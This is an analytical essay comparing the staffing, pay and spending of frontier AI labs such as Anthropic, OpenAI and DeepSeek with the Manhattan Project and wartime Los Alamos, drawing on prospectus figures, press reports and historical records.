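The labs have not stayed small, which counts against this view. Anthropic's workforce doubled about every eight and a half months between the end of 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI's has doubled about every eleven months since late 2023. Amodei made his remark about talent density near the end of a year in which Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to about 940, and it now has more than five times that number.

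DeepSeek has changed course most openly. In June 2026, shortly after reports that it had raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), it announced that it would at least double the staff of every department, according to AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments* (2026). The notice listed 33 kinds of job, including some in data-centre construction at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). DeepSeek has therefore begun to hire for work that other labs leave to the companies that rent them data centres. In September it advertised about 150 more posts.

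Defenders of the view can answer that the new staff run a business and that the model still comes from a small team. None of the 150 posts was in AI research. 字母榜's *大扩军之后，DeepSeek怎么走* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that producing one strong model depends on research judgment and efficient engineering, while running a service for many users takes a steady supply of compute, reliable systems and a bigger organisation. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted in Tao's *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (2026), thinks that competition as a whole is moving from training models to building systems around them.

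Anthropic's accounts partly support this answer. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to more than $6.6 million in the following year, so sales grew much faster than staff. A company gaining customers that quickly would need more people even if its models had become no harder to build.

However, building a model and running a business are harder to separate than this. Cui Tianyi, who leads the DeepSeek team that is hiring, said it needed so many engineers because users and requests were increasing sharply, and so were data, machines, training jobs, evaluations and agent environments. An agent environment is a simulated computer in which a model practises tasks such as fixing software. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek再度大规模招人*, reports that the platform some of the recruits will work on hosts thousands of these environments and that DeepSeek is using it to develop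 its next models. The next model therefore depends on the work of these engineers, although their job titles do not include "research".

DeepSeek may also have been small partly because it had long put little effort into post-training, the stage in which a lab teaches a model already trained on a vast amount of text to follow instructions and carry out tasks. According to 白鲸实验室, Liang regarded post-training as a job for big companies, but DeepSeek is now recruiting people to catch up. If that account is right, the staff of fewer than 200 that produced a model that impressed the world in January 2025 is too small for the work a leading lab has to do in 2026.

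Moonshot is the best remaining example of a lab that has stayed small. It has about 300 people and did not expand even after its Kimi K3 model became a great success. 白鲸实验室 describes it as the only independent Chinese developer still competing that has kept a small and stable team. One company is weak evidence for this view, particularly when its headcount is an estimate, but it shows that a lab can remain competitive for a time without growing as Anthropic and OpenAI have.

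### What the smallest teams started with

Small labs can start with equipment and expertise from an existing company. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had also founded. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China, and its engineers already knew how to run a large computing cluster. DeepSeek's staff count does not reflect the years they spent learning this. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit can likewise use their parent companies' data centres, software and lawyers.

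The French company Mistral had no corporate parent, but its three founders had experience from larger labs. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix were among the fourteen people who wrote Meta's LLaMA paper, and Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind. They started the company in spring 2023 and that September released Mistral 7B, whose paper lists eighteen authors. The model was very good for its size but much weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Mistral 7B is therefore better evidence that a small team can enter the field than that one can lead it.

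Published research saves even more labor. DeepSeek's first language model largely followed the design of Meta's LLaMA. DeepSeek then published its own improvements, and Moonshot used a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's for Kimi K2 in 2025. Each team avoided much of the trial and error that the previous one had gone through. A full count of the work behind Kimi K2 would include some of DeepSeek's and Meta's person-years, but there is no sensible way to decide how many.

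Relying on published research makes the small teams less impressive as feats of organisation, but it does not refute the argument about the spread of AI. A newcomer needs fewer people if others have already published the method, so the number of possible builders goes up. This help lasts only while the leading labs continue to publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic now disclose little about how they build their best models. A team that relies on other labs' papers will usually be some distance behind those labs.

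### Whether others could hire the same people

Amodei prefers small teams because he thinks a hundred exceptional people do better than a thousand ordinary ones. If he is right, a small team can still be hard to assemble, which weakens the argument that AI will spread widely because frontier teams are small. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers were electricians, pipefitters, machine operators and clerks. Every industrial country had such people, although few could spare so many during a war. The people who can lead the training of a frontier model are much rarer, and a handful of companies compete for them.

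Pay gives some idea of how scarce they are. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Most of this was salaries and share awards. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. That is an annual rate of about $1.2 million for each of the 5,300 people it had in September, and the true figure is higher if the company had fewer employees in those months.

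Anthropic's stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion from the year before, so it made up at least that much of the company's half-year total. A ministry has no shares to offer, so to compete with a fast-growing company it would have to pay a lot in cash or appeal to people's sense of duty, as the Manhattan Project could during wartime. These figures also reflect a boom in the value of AI companies, so they measure investors' expectations as well as the scarcity of the skills.

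DeepSeek's hiring suggests that the shortage is less severe than American pay implies. The company recruited many people straight from Chinese universities and trained them itself. In its 2026 hiring notice, it accepted interns for every post and promised newcomers the most important work from the start. A lab that can train its own researchers does not have to outbid OpenAI for experienced ones, but it does need experienced people to teach them and enough chips for them to learn on. Most of the labs that have managed this are in the United States or China.

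## The view that frontier AI already outspends the Manhattan Project

Counting money instead of people reverses the comparison. The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion, or roughly $35 billion in 2026 dollars adjusted for consumer prices. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $35 billion.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of American GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* makes a similar comparison. On this view, a lab's small staff is misleading because the lab spends its money on machines, while the army spent its money on plants and the crews who built them. If a frontier lab costs as much as the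 Manhattan Project did, few governments can afford one, even with a small staff.

Both comparisons cover a whole industry, and Aschenbrenner's rests on a forecast. Looking at what individual labs have actually spent is a stricter test. Anthropic's prospectus shows its spending, and leaks and investor reports give a good idea of OpenAI's.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its operating loss was $693 million, so its operating expenses must have been $16.979 billion. It spent $3.152 billion of that on personnel, a little over a third of what it spent on compute and infrastructure.

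Some of the remaining $4.9 billion probably goes to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for selling Claude to their cloud customers. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in those six months, according to *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic counts these sales as its own revenue, so whatever the cloud companies keep should appear among its costs. The amount is unknown, and *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not publishing what it pays each partner.

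An amended prospectus added third-quarter figures, which are reported in *Anthropic*, Sacra's company profile for investors. The table combines them with the figures for the first half. Total expenses are revenue minus the operating result.

| 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
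| All other operating expenses | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 15.7 |
| Total operating expenses | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| Operating result | –1.7 | +1.0 | –0.6 | –1.3 |

Anthropic's expenses over nine months were therefore about as high as the Manhattan Project's up to the end of 1945. Its expenses in the third quarter alone nearly matched the project's in 1944, the project's most expensive year, when it spent the equivalent of about $18 billion.

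*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the third-quarter total includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity, which has little to do with building AI. Another $5.0 billion paid for compute that Anthropic rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. The same sum would have bought more computing if Anthropic had arranged it a year ahead, so spending can rise faster than capacity. The army also paid extra for speed, so the higher prices are no reason to leave out the $5.0 billion.

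Anthropic's profit for the quarter was 15% of revenue, excluding stock-based pay and the charitable charges, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its adjusted operating expenses were therefore about $14.4 billion. This figure is better for comparison with OpenAI's figures, which are also adjusted.

Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to its spending. The company lost $104.0 billion over the nine months, roughly three times the cost of the Manhattan Project, but $94.3 billion of that came from convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar contracts. The shares Anthropic owed these investors became more valuable as the company did. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, even though Anthropic paid no cash.

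### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI does not publish accounts, but journalists have seen some results it shared with investors. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Adding the loss to the revenue gives spending of $20.9 billion. For the second quarter, revenue of $6.7 billion and a loss of $10.1 billion give spending of $16.8 billion. OpenAI therefore spent $37.7 billion in six months, slightly more than the Manhattan Project did in total.

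The true figure is probably higher. Dina does not define the adjustment, but companies normally use one to exclude stock-based pay, as Anthropic does, and OpenAI pays its staff heavily in shares. The figure also excludes capital expenditure. In addition, OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners, while Anthropic counts the full amount. This lowers OpenAI's revenue and apparent spending equally, so OpenAI may outspend Anthropic by more than the figures of $20.9 billion and $14.4 billion suggest.

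In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The figures come from OpenAI's audited statement, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to the newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

### The other labs

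OpenAI and Anthropic already outspend the Manhattan Project, but most labs spend far less. Among the other independent labs, xAI comes closest. Bloomberg reported in January 2026, citing internal documents, that xAI had used $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025. xAI was building its own data centres, so the figure includes both running costs and capital expenditure. SpaceX absorbed the company in February 2026.

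The two Chinese labs that have published share prospectuses are smaller by a factor of about a hundred. Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan ($220 million) on research and development in the first half of 2025, mostly on compute, and MiniMax spent about $180 million in the first nine months. Each spent several times its revenue. At those rates, Zhipu would take about eighty years to spend as much as the Manhattan Project did, and MiniMax would take nearly 150.

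Mistral publishes little about its costs, but the money it has raised roughly limits what it could have spent. Investors had put less than €3 billion into the company by the end of 2025, including €1.7 billion that September. Unless it borrowed heavily or earned far more than it has reported, it must have spent less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's cost by then.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit may well spend as much as OpenAI or Anthropic. Their parent companies do not report the AI units' costs separately, so an outsider would have to guess how much of the cost of data centres that also run search engines and advertising belongs to those units.

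### DeepSeek's training runs and DeepSeek's total costs

DeepSeek became the standard counterexample because its technical report on V3 put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. The company calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In January 2025, many commentators compared this figure with the billions that American labs were raising and concluded that the Americans were wasting their money.

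The comparison was wrong because $5.576 million is the cost of a single successful training run. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's report. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips used for the run. The published cost of R1, the model that made the company famous, is even smaller. DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that R1 took $294,000 of compute, but this covered only an additional stage of training that started from V3.

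Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are several hundred times higher. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. In his essay on export controls, Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. He added that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars. When one training run is compared with another, DeepSeek's was perhaps five or ten times cheaper, rather than a thousand times cheaper, than Anthropic's.

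These estimates are uncertain. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls on chips, and SemiAnalysis inferred purchases that DeepSeek has never confirmed. The hedge fund High-Flyer also used some of the machines. Even if the estimates are double the true amount, DeepSeek had spent hundreds of millions of dollars before it could carry out a $5.6 million training run.

The best available figure for 2026 is the money DeepSeek reportedly raised, more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). This is a budget for several years, not a record of spending. Even if DeepSeek spent all of it, that would be about a fifth of the Manhattan Project's cost. But DeepSeek once seemed to prove that frontier AI was cheap, and it would not have raised so much unless it expected higher costs.

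Some of the original saving was real. Epoch AI notes that developers spend most of their compute finding out what works, so a competitor who learns this from the leaders can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost.

### The large technology companies

People who say that AI outspends the Manhattan Project many times over usually have the large technology companies in mind. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. This year's total of up to $740 billion is about 21 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

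Only part of this spending serves frontier AI. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, and all four companies build data centres for ordinary cloud computing, advertising or video. Much of the AI capacity also goes to users other than frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter. Epoch AI concludes that frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, even when the labs inside Google and Meta are included.

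If three-quarters of the $740 billion goes on AI, and frontier labs use between a quarter and a half of what that money buys, their share would be roughly $140 billion to $280 billion. The three-quarters figure is a guess. The quarter-to-half range describes chips in use at the end of 2025, and the labs may take a larger share of new ones. Even the low end is four times the Manhattan Project's total cost. The gap is smaller relative to the size of the economy, since Berg and Ho estimate that the project's peak year was equivalent to $122 billion on that basis.

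Adding this money to the labs' own spending would count a data centre twice if Microsoft built it and OpenAI rents it.

### The objection that customers are paying

The Manhattan Project sold nothing, whereas Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months and uses many of its chips to answer customers' requests. A supermarket chain can also spend $35 billion a year, but that total isn't comparable with the cost of the bomb because most of it buys goods to resell. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic "is no longer a lab" but a business.

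The objection has grown stronger with time. In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, according to Lorica. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. That fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when the company was buying expensive short-term capacity, but revenue still exceeded the entire compute bill, including the cost of training new models.

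One way to account for this is to count only the spending that customers did not cover. By late October 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It had thus used about $10 billion of its investors' money since its founding in 2021, less than a third of the Manhattan Project's cost. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they consumed, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

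The result for OpenAI is the opposite. Its operating loss in 2025 and its adjusted losses in the second and third quarters of 2026 total $41.9 billion, excluding the first quarter of 2026. The objection therefore lowers OpenAI's figure, but the spending its customers did not cover still exceeds the whole cost of the Manhattan Project.

Subtracting revenue, however, makes a lab look smaller whenever it sells more, even if it is training larger models than before. By this measure, Anthropic cost almost nothing to run in the second quarter of 2026, although it spent $5.6 billion on compute. A government considering building its own model needs to know how much the work cost, regardless of who paid for it. For that purpose, it is better to subtract the cost of serving customers than to subtract revenue.

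### How labs divide their compute

Besides training and inference, a lab uses compute for research, some of it on methods that may never reach a product. Training ends in a final run that produces the model the lab releases. Whether running a model counts as inference depends on the purpose. When labs run models to write synthetic data, which is text used to train the next model, Epoch AI counts that as research and development.

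The best evidence is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used figures from The Information and the New York Times, which reported that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. OpenAI owned few AI chips at the time, so its rent covered nearly all the compute it used. Epoch AI estimates total compute for research and development at about $5 billion, more than the $4 billion reported for training and research, possibly because the $1 billion for research is only one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. With either number, research and development took roughly 70% of OpenAI's compute spending and inference about 30%.

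Only about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion, paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, and Epoch AI had to infer the cost of each run, but it explains why statements about "the cost of training a model" vary so much. OpenAI's 2024 costs were about $0.5 billion counting only final runs, $5 billion counting all development, and nearly $7 billion counting all compute.

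The Manhattan Project's total includes pilot plants and parallel methods, so the right comparison is with OpenAI's spending on all development, including false starts, rather than on final training runs alone. Excluding inference is also fair, because the usual total for the bomb excludes some of the cost of using it.

Inference has probably taken a growing share of compute spending since 2024. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025. OpenAI paid Microsoft close to $17 billion that year, mostly for compute but partly as a share of its revenue. Research and development would then equal a little over half of what OpenAI paid Microsoft. This estimate could be far off, because it mixes a projection with audited accounts and ignores smaller suppliers, but a fall in development's share from 70% is consistent with OpenAI serving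 about a billion people by then.

Spending on development rose even as its share fell, because OpenAI was adding computing capacity so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. A million such chips could handle dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

Anthropic does not publish how it divides its compute, how much text its models process for customers, or what each unit of text costs. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to require disclosure of the last two, which would let anyone estimate the cost of inference and subtract it from the total.

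### The comparison without inference

Because the exact share of compute spending that goes to development isn't available, the table gives yearly rates for shares of 30%, 50% and 70%. The Anthropic estimates are based on the $18.8 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in nine months. The OpenAI estimates are based on the assumption that compute made up half of the $37.7 billion it spent from April to September 2026, in line with its 2025 accounts.

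| Share of compute used for development | Anthropic, per year | OpenAI, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $7.5 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 50% | $12.5 billion | $18.9 billion |
| 70% | $17.6 billion | $26.4 billion |

The Manhattan Project's busiest year cost about $18 billion. If half of compute spending goes to development, which is close to the estimate for OpenAI in 2025, OpenAI is spending slightly more than that on development compute and Anthropic about 70% as much. Counting half of Anthropic's personnel expenses as researchers' pay, at the rate of the first half of 2026, would add about $3.2 billion a year and bring its total to $15.7 billion.

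The share Anthropic actually spends on development could be near the bottom of the range, since its sales have grown so fast and serving customers takes a lot of computing. But it has a strong reason to keep spending on new models. Models less than about six months old brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, so a lab that stopped developing new ones would soon have little to sell. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, could stop building plants once it had enough.

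In total cost, the Manhattan Project still compares well with any one lab. OpenAI's spending on compute for development was about $5 billion in 2024, a projected $9 billion in 2025 and, assuming an even split, $9.4 billion from April to September 2026. These figures total roughly $23 billion, about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's cost. They omit the first quarter of 2026 and all of the researchers' pay, which together could add $10 billion or more. OpenAI has therefore probably spent about as much on development since the start of 2024 as the United States spent on the bomb.

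## The view that an AI lab is the counterpart of Los Alamos

Some people compare a frontier lab with Los Alamos alone, because both do the design work and leave the heavy industry to others. On this view, a lab's staff and budget should not be compared with the totals for the whole Manhattan Project.

Nobody seems to have defended this view at length. *AI Sovereignty* comes close when it describes model builders as the tip of a pyramid. The best support comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, although he does not compare labs with Los Alamos himself. His *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) divides the work on the bomb into "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people can make, and "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labor can buy. He puts all the project's scientific work at only 8% of its cost, but thinks this understates how hard that work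 was. Good scientists were so scarce during the war that no government could have hired many more of them at any price.

The balance between insight and laborious effort also depended on the type of bomb. Enriching uranium took an enormous industrial effort, but the uranium bomb was fairly easy to design because it worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. Plutonium was cheaper to make but would have fizzled in a gun-type bomb. It needed an implosion bomb, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and Ord ranks this among the hardest parts of the project. The design laboratory's share of the difficulty therefore varied, and an AI lab's share could also change if someone found a way to train models with much less compute.

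The fame of Los Alamos may make the comparison more attractive than it should be. Wellerstein points out that histories of the bomb dwell on Los Alamos and often treat the factories as an afterthought. He suggests this is because stories about scientists are more exciting than stories about large buildings, and because the government could declassify the physics more easily than the engineering.

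### The staff of Los Alamos

Edward Wilder, a naval officer who arrived at Los Alamos in March 1944, remembered a story that the army had originally planned to lock up 300 of the best scientists, engineers and technicians and tell them to build the bomb. The laboratory soon had more people than that. David Hawkins, an administrator there who wrote the Manhattan District's history of the laboratory, found that its working population doubled about every nine months.

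Hawkins counts 2,231 staff at the laboratory in May 1945, including 1,109 civilians and 1,055 soldiers of the Special Engineer Detachment. The remaining 67 were probably members of the Women's Army Corps. Counting back from that total at his growth rate gives rough totals for earlier dates.

| Date | Laboratory staff | Residents of the town |
|---|---|---|
| January 1943 | not yet open | about 1,500, mostly construction workers |
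| June 1943 | 180 to 380 (estimate) | |
| June 1944 | about 950 (estimate) | |
| End of 1944 | about 1,500 (estimate) | 5,675 |
| May 1945 | 2,231 | |
| During 1945 | | about 8,200 |

The low estimate for June 1943 comes from the payroll. In June 1945 civilians earned about $305,000, or $275 each. At that average, the $50,000 paid to salaried staff in June 1943 would cover about 180 people, and the $160,000 paid a year later would cover about 580. The other 370 or so people in June 1944 would have been soldiers.

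This casts doubt on the statement by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the wartime laboratory's successor, that nearly 475 of the detachment's soldiers were there by the end of 1943. According to Hawkins, the wartime laboratory learned only in November 1943 that a group of newly trained soldiers would be available at the start of 1944. The share of staff in uniform is also uncertain. Hawkins puts it at half by May 1945, while the Y-12 National Security Complex, which now runs part of the Oak Ridge site, puts it at 42% at the height of the war effort.

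Scientists were the largest group among the civilians, and technicians were the largest among the soldiers. Of the soldiers, 29% had college degrees. If half the civilians were scientists, adding the soldiers with degrees gives about 860 people with scientific training. This rough estimate suggests that most of the staff were technicians, machinists, clerks and laborers. Some of the technicians did more than routine work. Robert Seidel's *Scientists in uniform* describes soldiers who ran punched-card calculators for the physicist Richard Feynman without knowing what the numbers meant. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they invented faster methods and worked at night.

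The town's population is a poor guide to the size of the laboratory because it included families, builders, guards and cooks. Edith Truslow, who wrote the Manhattan District's volume on the town, reports that the army authorized up to 495 military police. Another 465 soldiers ran the power plant, garages and mess halls. These two units alone were over 40% as large as the laboratory. Nobody took an official census until April 1946, which may be why the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* gives a population of only 6,000 by 1945.

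### What Los Alamos cost, with and without Chicago and Berkeley

Los Alamos cost $74 million to the end of 1945, or about $1.4 billion in 2026 dollars. If the staff doubled every nine months from April 1943 until May 1945 and then stayed level, they worked about 2,600 person-years by the end of August 1945 and 3,400 by the end of the year. Dividing the $74 million by 3,400 gives about $22,000 per person-year, nearly three times the average for the whole Manhattan Project. The true figure is probably lower, because the $74 million seems to include construction, while Hawkins's staff count leaves out construction workers.

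Some of the project's most important research took place elsewhere, especially at the universities of Chicago and California. Brookings lists $69.7 million for research and development outside Los Alamos but does not break it down by site. Adding all of it nearly doubles the cost, to $144 million, or $2.7 billion in 2026 dollars.

Staff would rise by at least as much. Ord cites an estimate by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a group that preserved the project's history, that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part nationwide, a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. That would put at least 2,000 scientists at Los Alamos, which is hard to believe for any one date because the entire staff in May 1945 was 2,231. The estimate may count everyone who ever took part, or use a broad definition of "scientist". If the proportions are right, and those 2,231 people were a third to a half of the project's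 research staff, the total was about 4,500 to 6,700, roughly the size of Anthropic today.

Whether to include Chicago and Berkeley depends on the AI lab. Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory worked mainly on reactors for making plutonium, and Berkeley developed the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium. Both did research for the factories, so their closest counterparts in AI are Nvidia's chip designers. An independent lab such as Anthropic is better compared with Los Alamos alone. Google designs its own chips as well as its models, so a total that includes Chicago and Berkeley makes more sense for it.

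The division was not strict even in wartime. Chicago was responsible for the physics of the bomb until Los Alamos opened, and in late 1944 the project moved as many scientists as it could spare from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, according to Atomic Archive.

### Los Alamos beside Anthropic and MiniMax

Anthropic and MiniMax are good examples of a large and a small lab, because both have published their staff numbers and spending. MiniMax reported its research and development spending separately. For Anthropic, the table gives total operating expenses and a rough figure for development, which assumes that half of its compute and personnel costs go to development. Amounts are in 2026 dollars, except MiniMax's, which are in 2025 dollars.

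| | Los Alamos | Anthropic | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,231 (May 1945) | about 5,300 (September 2026) | 385 (September 2025) |
| Total spending per year | about $0.5 billion | about $46 billion | |
| Total spending per person-year | about $400,000 | $10 million to $12 million | |
| Development spending per person-year | about $400,000 | about $4 million | about $600,000 |

Anthropic has more than twice as many people as wartime Los Alamos had, and since the start of 2023 it has used about twice as many person-years as Los Alamos needed to produce the bombs. MiniMax has about a sixth of Los Alamos's wartime staff. DeepSeek used fewer than 300 person-years up to the release of V3, about a ninth of what Los Alamos used.

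The comparison with Los Alamos suits a small lab's budget much better than a leading lab's. MiniMax spends about one and a half times as much per head as Los Alamos did, which is close given how rough the estimates are. Anthropic spends about ten times as much per head on development alone, and compute is only part of the reason. The average civilian at Los Alamos earned about $61,000 a year in 2026 dollars, while Anthropic's personnel expenses come to about $1.2 million per employee. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more than twice as much on its staff as Los Alamos cost in total.

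### What labs have in common with Los Alamos

Like Los Alamos, an AI lab depends on specialists whom it cannot easily replace. Secrecy kept Los Alamos from sending recruiters to universities, so it relied on an official in Washington and a national register of scientists. It also had to protect its staff from the draft, since the average scientist was 29. Scientists seldom left, but skilled workers left much more often, which Hawkins attributed partly to a difference in motivation.

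Los Alamos did not have to pay salaries as high as those at AI labs. It matched many scientists' previous salaries, and its pay plan did not provide for raises beyond a salary of $400 a month, about $89,000 a year in 2026 dollars.

Los Alamos also resembled an AI lab in relying on outside industry. It had to have a bomb ready by the time the factories had made enough material for one. In the summer of 1943, the delivery estimates it received were so vague and contradictory that its governing board said it could not make a schedule. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November. An AI lab knows far more about its suppliers' plans, but it too must schedule its work around machines that others deliver, or pay extra for compute at short notice, as Anthropic did.

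Los Alamos and the AI labs also both took on more engineering work as they grew, which suggests that a design laboratory can need a lot of engineering even when other organisations run the factories. The army had expected a small community of researchers, but by 1945 more than half the staff worked in the machine shops and three mainly engineering divisions. The site that made the bomb's explosive parts ran day and night, six days a week. Its workers had at first shaped the explosives with handsaws and rasps, because the planners had underestimated the job and provided no building for machining. DeepSeek has similarly been hiring engineers to run its growing systems.

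### Where the comparison breaks down

Los Alamos had one customer, the army, so it didn't need salespeople or engineers to keep a service running for the public. Without such employees, Anthropic would have somewhere between 2,700 and 4,000 people, still more than Los Alamos had.

AI labs and Los Alamos differ more in their experiments. Fissile material was the most expensive thing the Manhattan Project made, but Los Alamos could do much of its research with small samples or none. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, the laboratory rehearsed with a large stack of ordinary explosives containing a little radioactive material. Trinity used only one of the project's four wartime devices.

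An AI lab's experiments can use far more compute than its final training runs, as OpenAI's did in 2024. The lab has to test ideas on the same kind of chips that it uses for the finished model, and small trials do not always show what will work at a larger scale. It therefore needs far more of its industry's output for research than Los Alamos did.

The budgets also differ in whether they include this input. Los Alamos received its uranium and plutonium without paying for them, while an AI lab's rent covers its suppliers' chips, buildings and electricity. The plants and pilot works that made the fissile material cost about nineteen times as much as Los Alamos. If Los Alamos had bought their output at cost, its budget would have been about $1.5 billion in the dollars of the time instead of $74 million. Comparing an AI lab's total spending with the $74 million therefore includes the cost of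 heavy industry for the AI lab but not for Los Alamos. Staff numbers are not affected, since neither count includes the suppliers' workers.

The wartime plants also existed to supply Los Alamos. By the time of the Trinity test, Los Alamos had received all the highly enriched uranium the project had made. If it had failed to make implosion work, Hanford's plutonium would have been useless in the war. AI data centres are becoming more specialized, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI are spending billions on a new kind of data centre that can cover dozens of football fields. But the owner of a data centre can still rent the chips to another lab if the one using them fails.

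## Whether to count the chips, data centres and electricity that labs buy

Most of the disagreement about the size of frontier labs is about whether to count their suppliers. The Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 125,000 includes the contractors' staff who built and ran its plants, while a lab's headcount leaves out nearly everyone who builds and runs its data centres. A fair comparison has to include suppliers for both or exclude them for both.

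Anthropic leaves almost all of its physical work to others. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. That was less than 3% of its total spending, and it spent more than 18 times as much on compute as on property and equipment. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, spent nearly three-quarters of its money on plant.

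Suppliers can borrow and build because Anthropic has promised to pay them. A developer can show a bank a signed lease and get a construction loan. One company that bought Google's AI chips to lease to Anthropic has, according to capefearadvisors, about $35 billion of debt, which is roughly what the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money. The chip company Broadcom, not Anthropic, guarantees $29 billion of that debt.

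### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's contracts differ by about $170 billion. Tully gives $630 billion for seven infrastructure contracts, while Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion. The amounts reported for individual suppliers in October 2026 explain most of the gap.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud computing | $114.5 billion | Minimum, to July 2033 |
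| Amazon | $110.0 billion | Minimum, to April 2036 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | To 2029, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum, to June 2033 |
| Nscale and Lambda | about $85 billion | |
| Broadcom, leases of Google-designed chips | about $161 billion | Five-year leases |
| Seven suppliers | about $636 billion | |
| Google, further chips for 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | Estimate, no fixed minimum |
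| Total with the estimate | $761 billion to $786 billion | |

Rijo gives the amount for Google's cloud, and Forlini gives the amount for SpaceX. The amounts for Amazon and Microsoft and the dates of the cloud contracts come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The Broadcom leases come from Parekh (2026), *AI*, a newsletter post that also puts the total at about $800 billion. Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies, and their figure is the remainder of the $475 billion that Kahn's total includes for cloud purchases. Tully's seven contracts are therefore probably with these seven suppliers, and the higher total probably adds the further Google chips.

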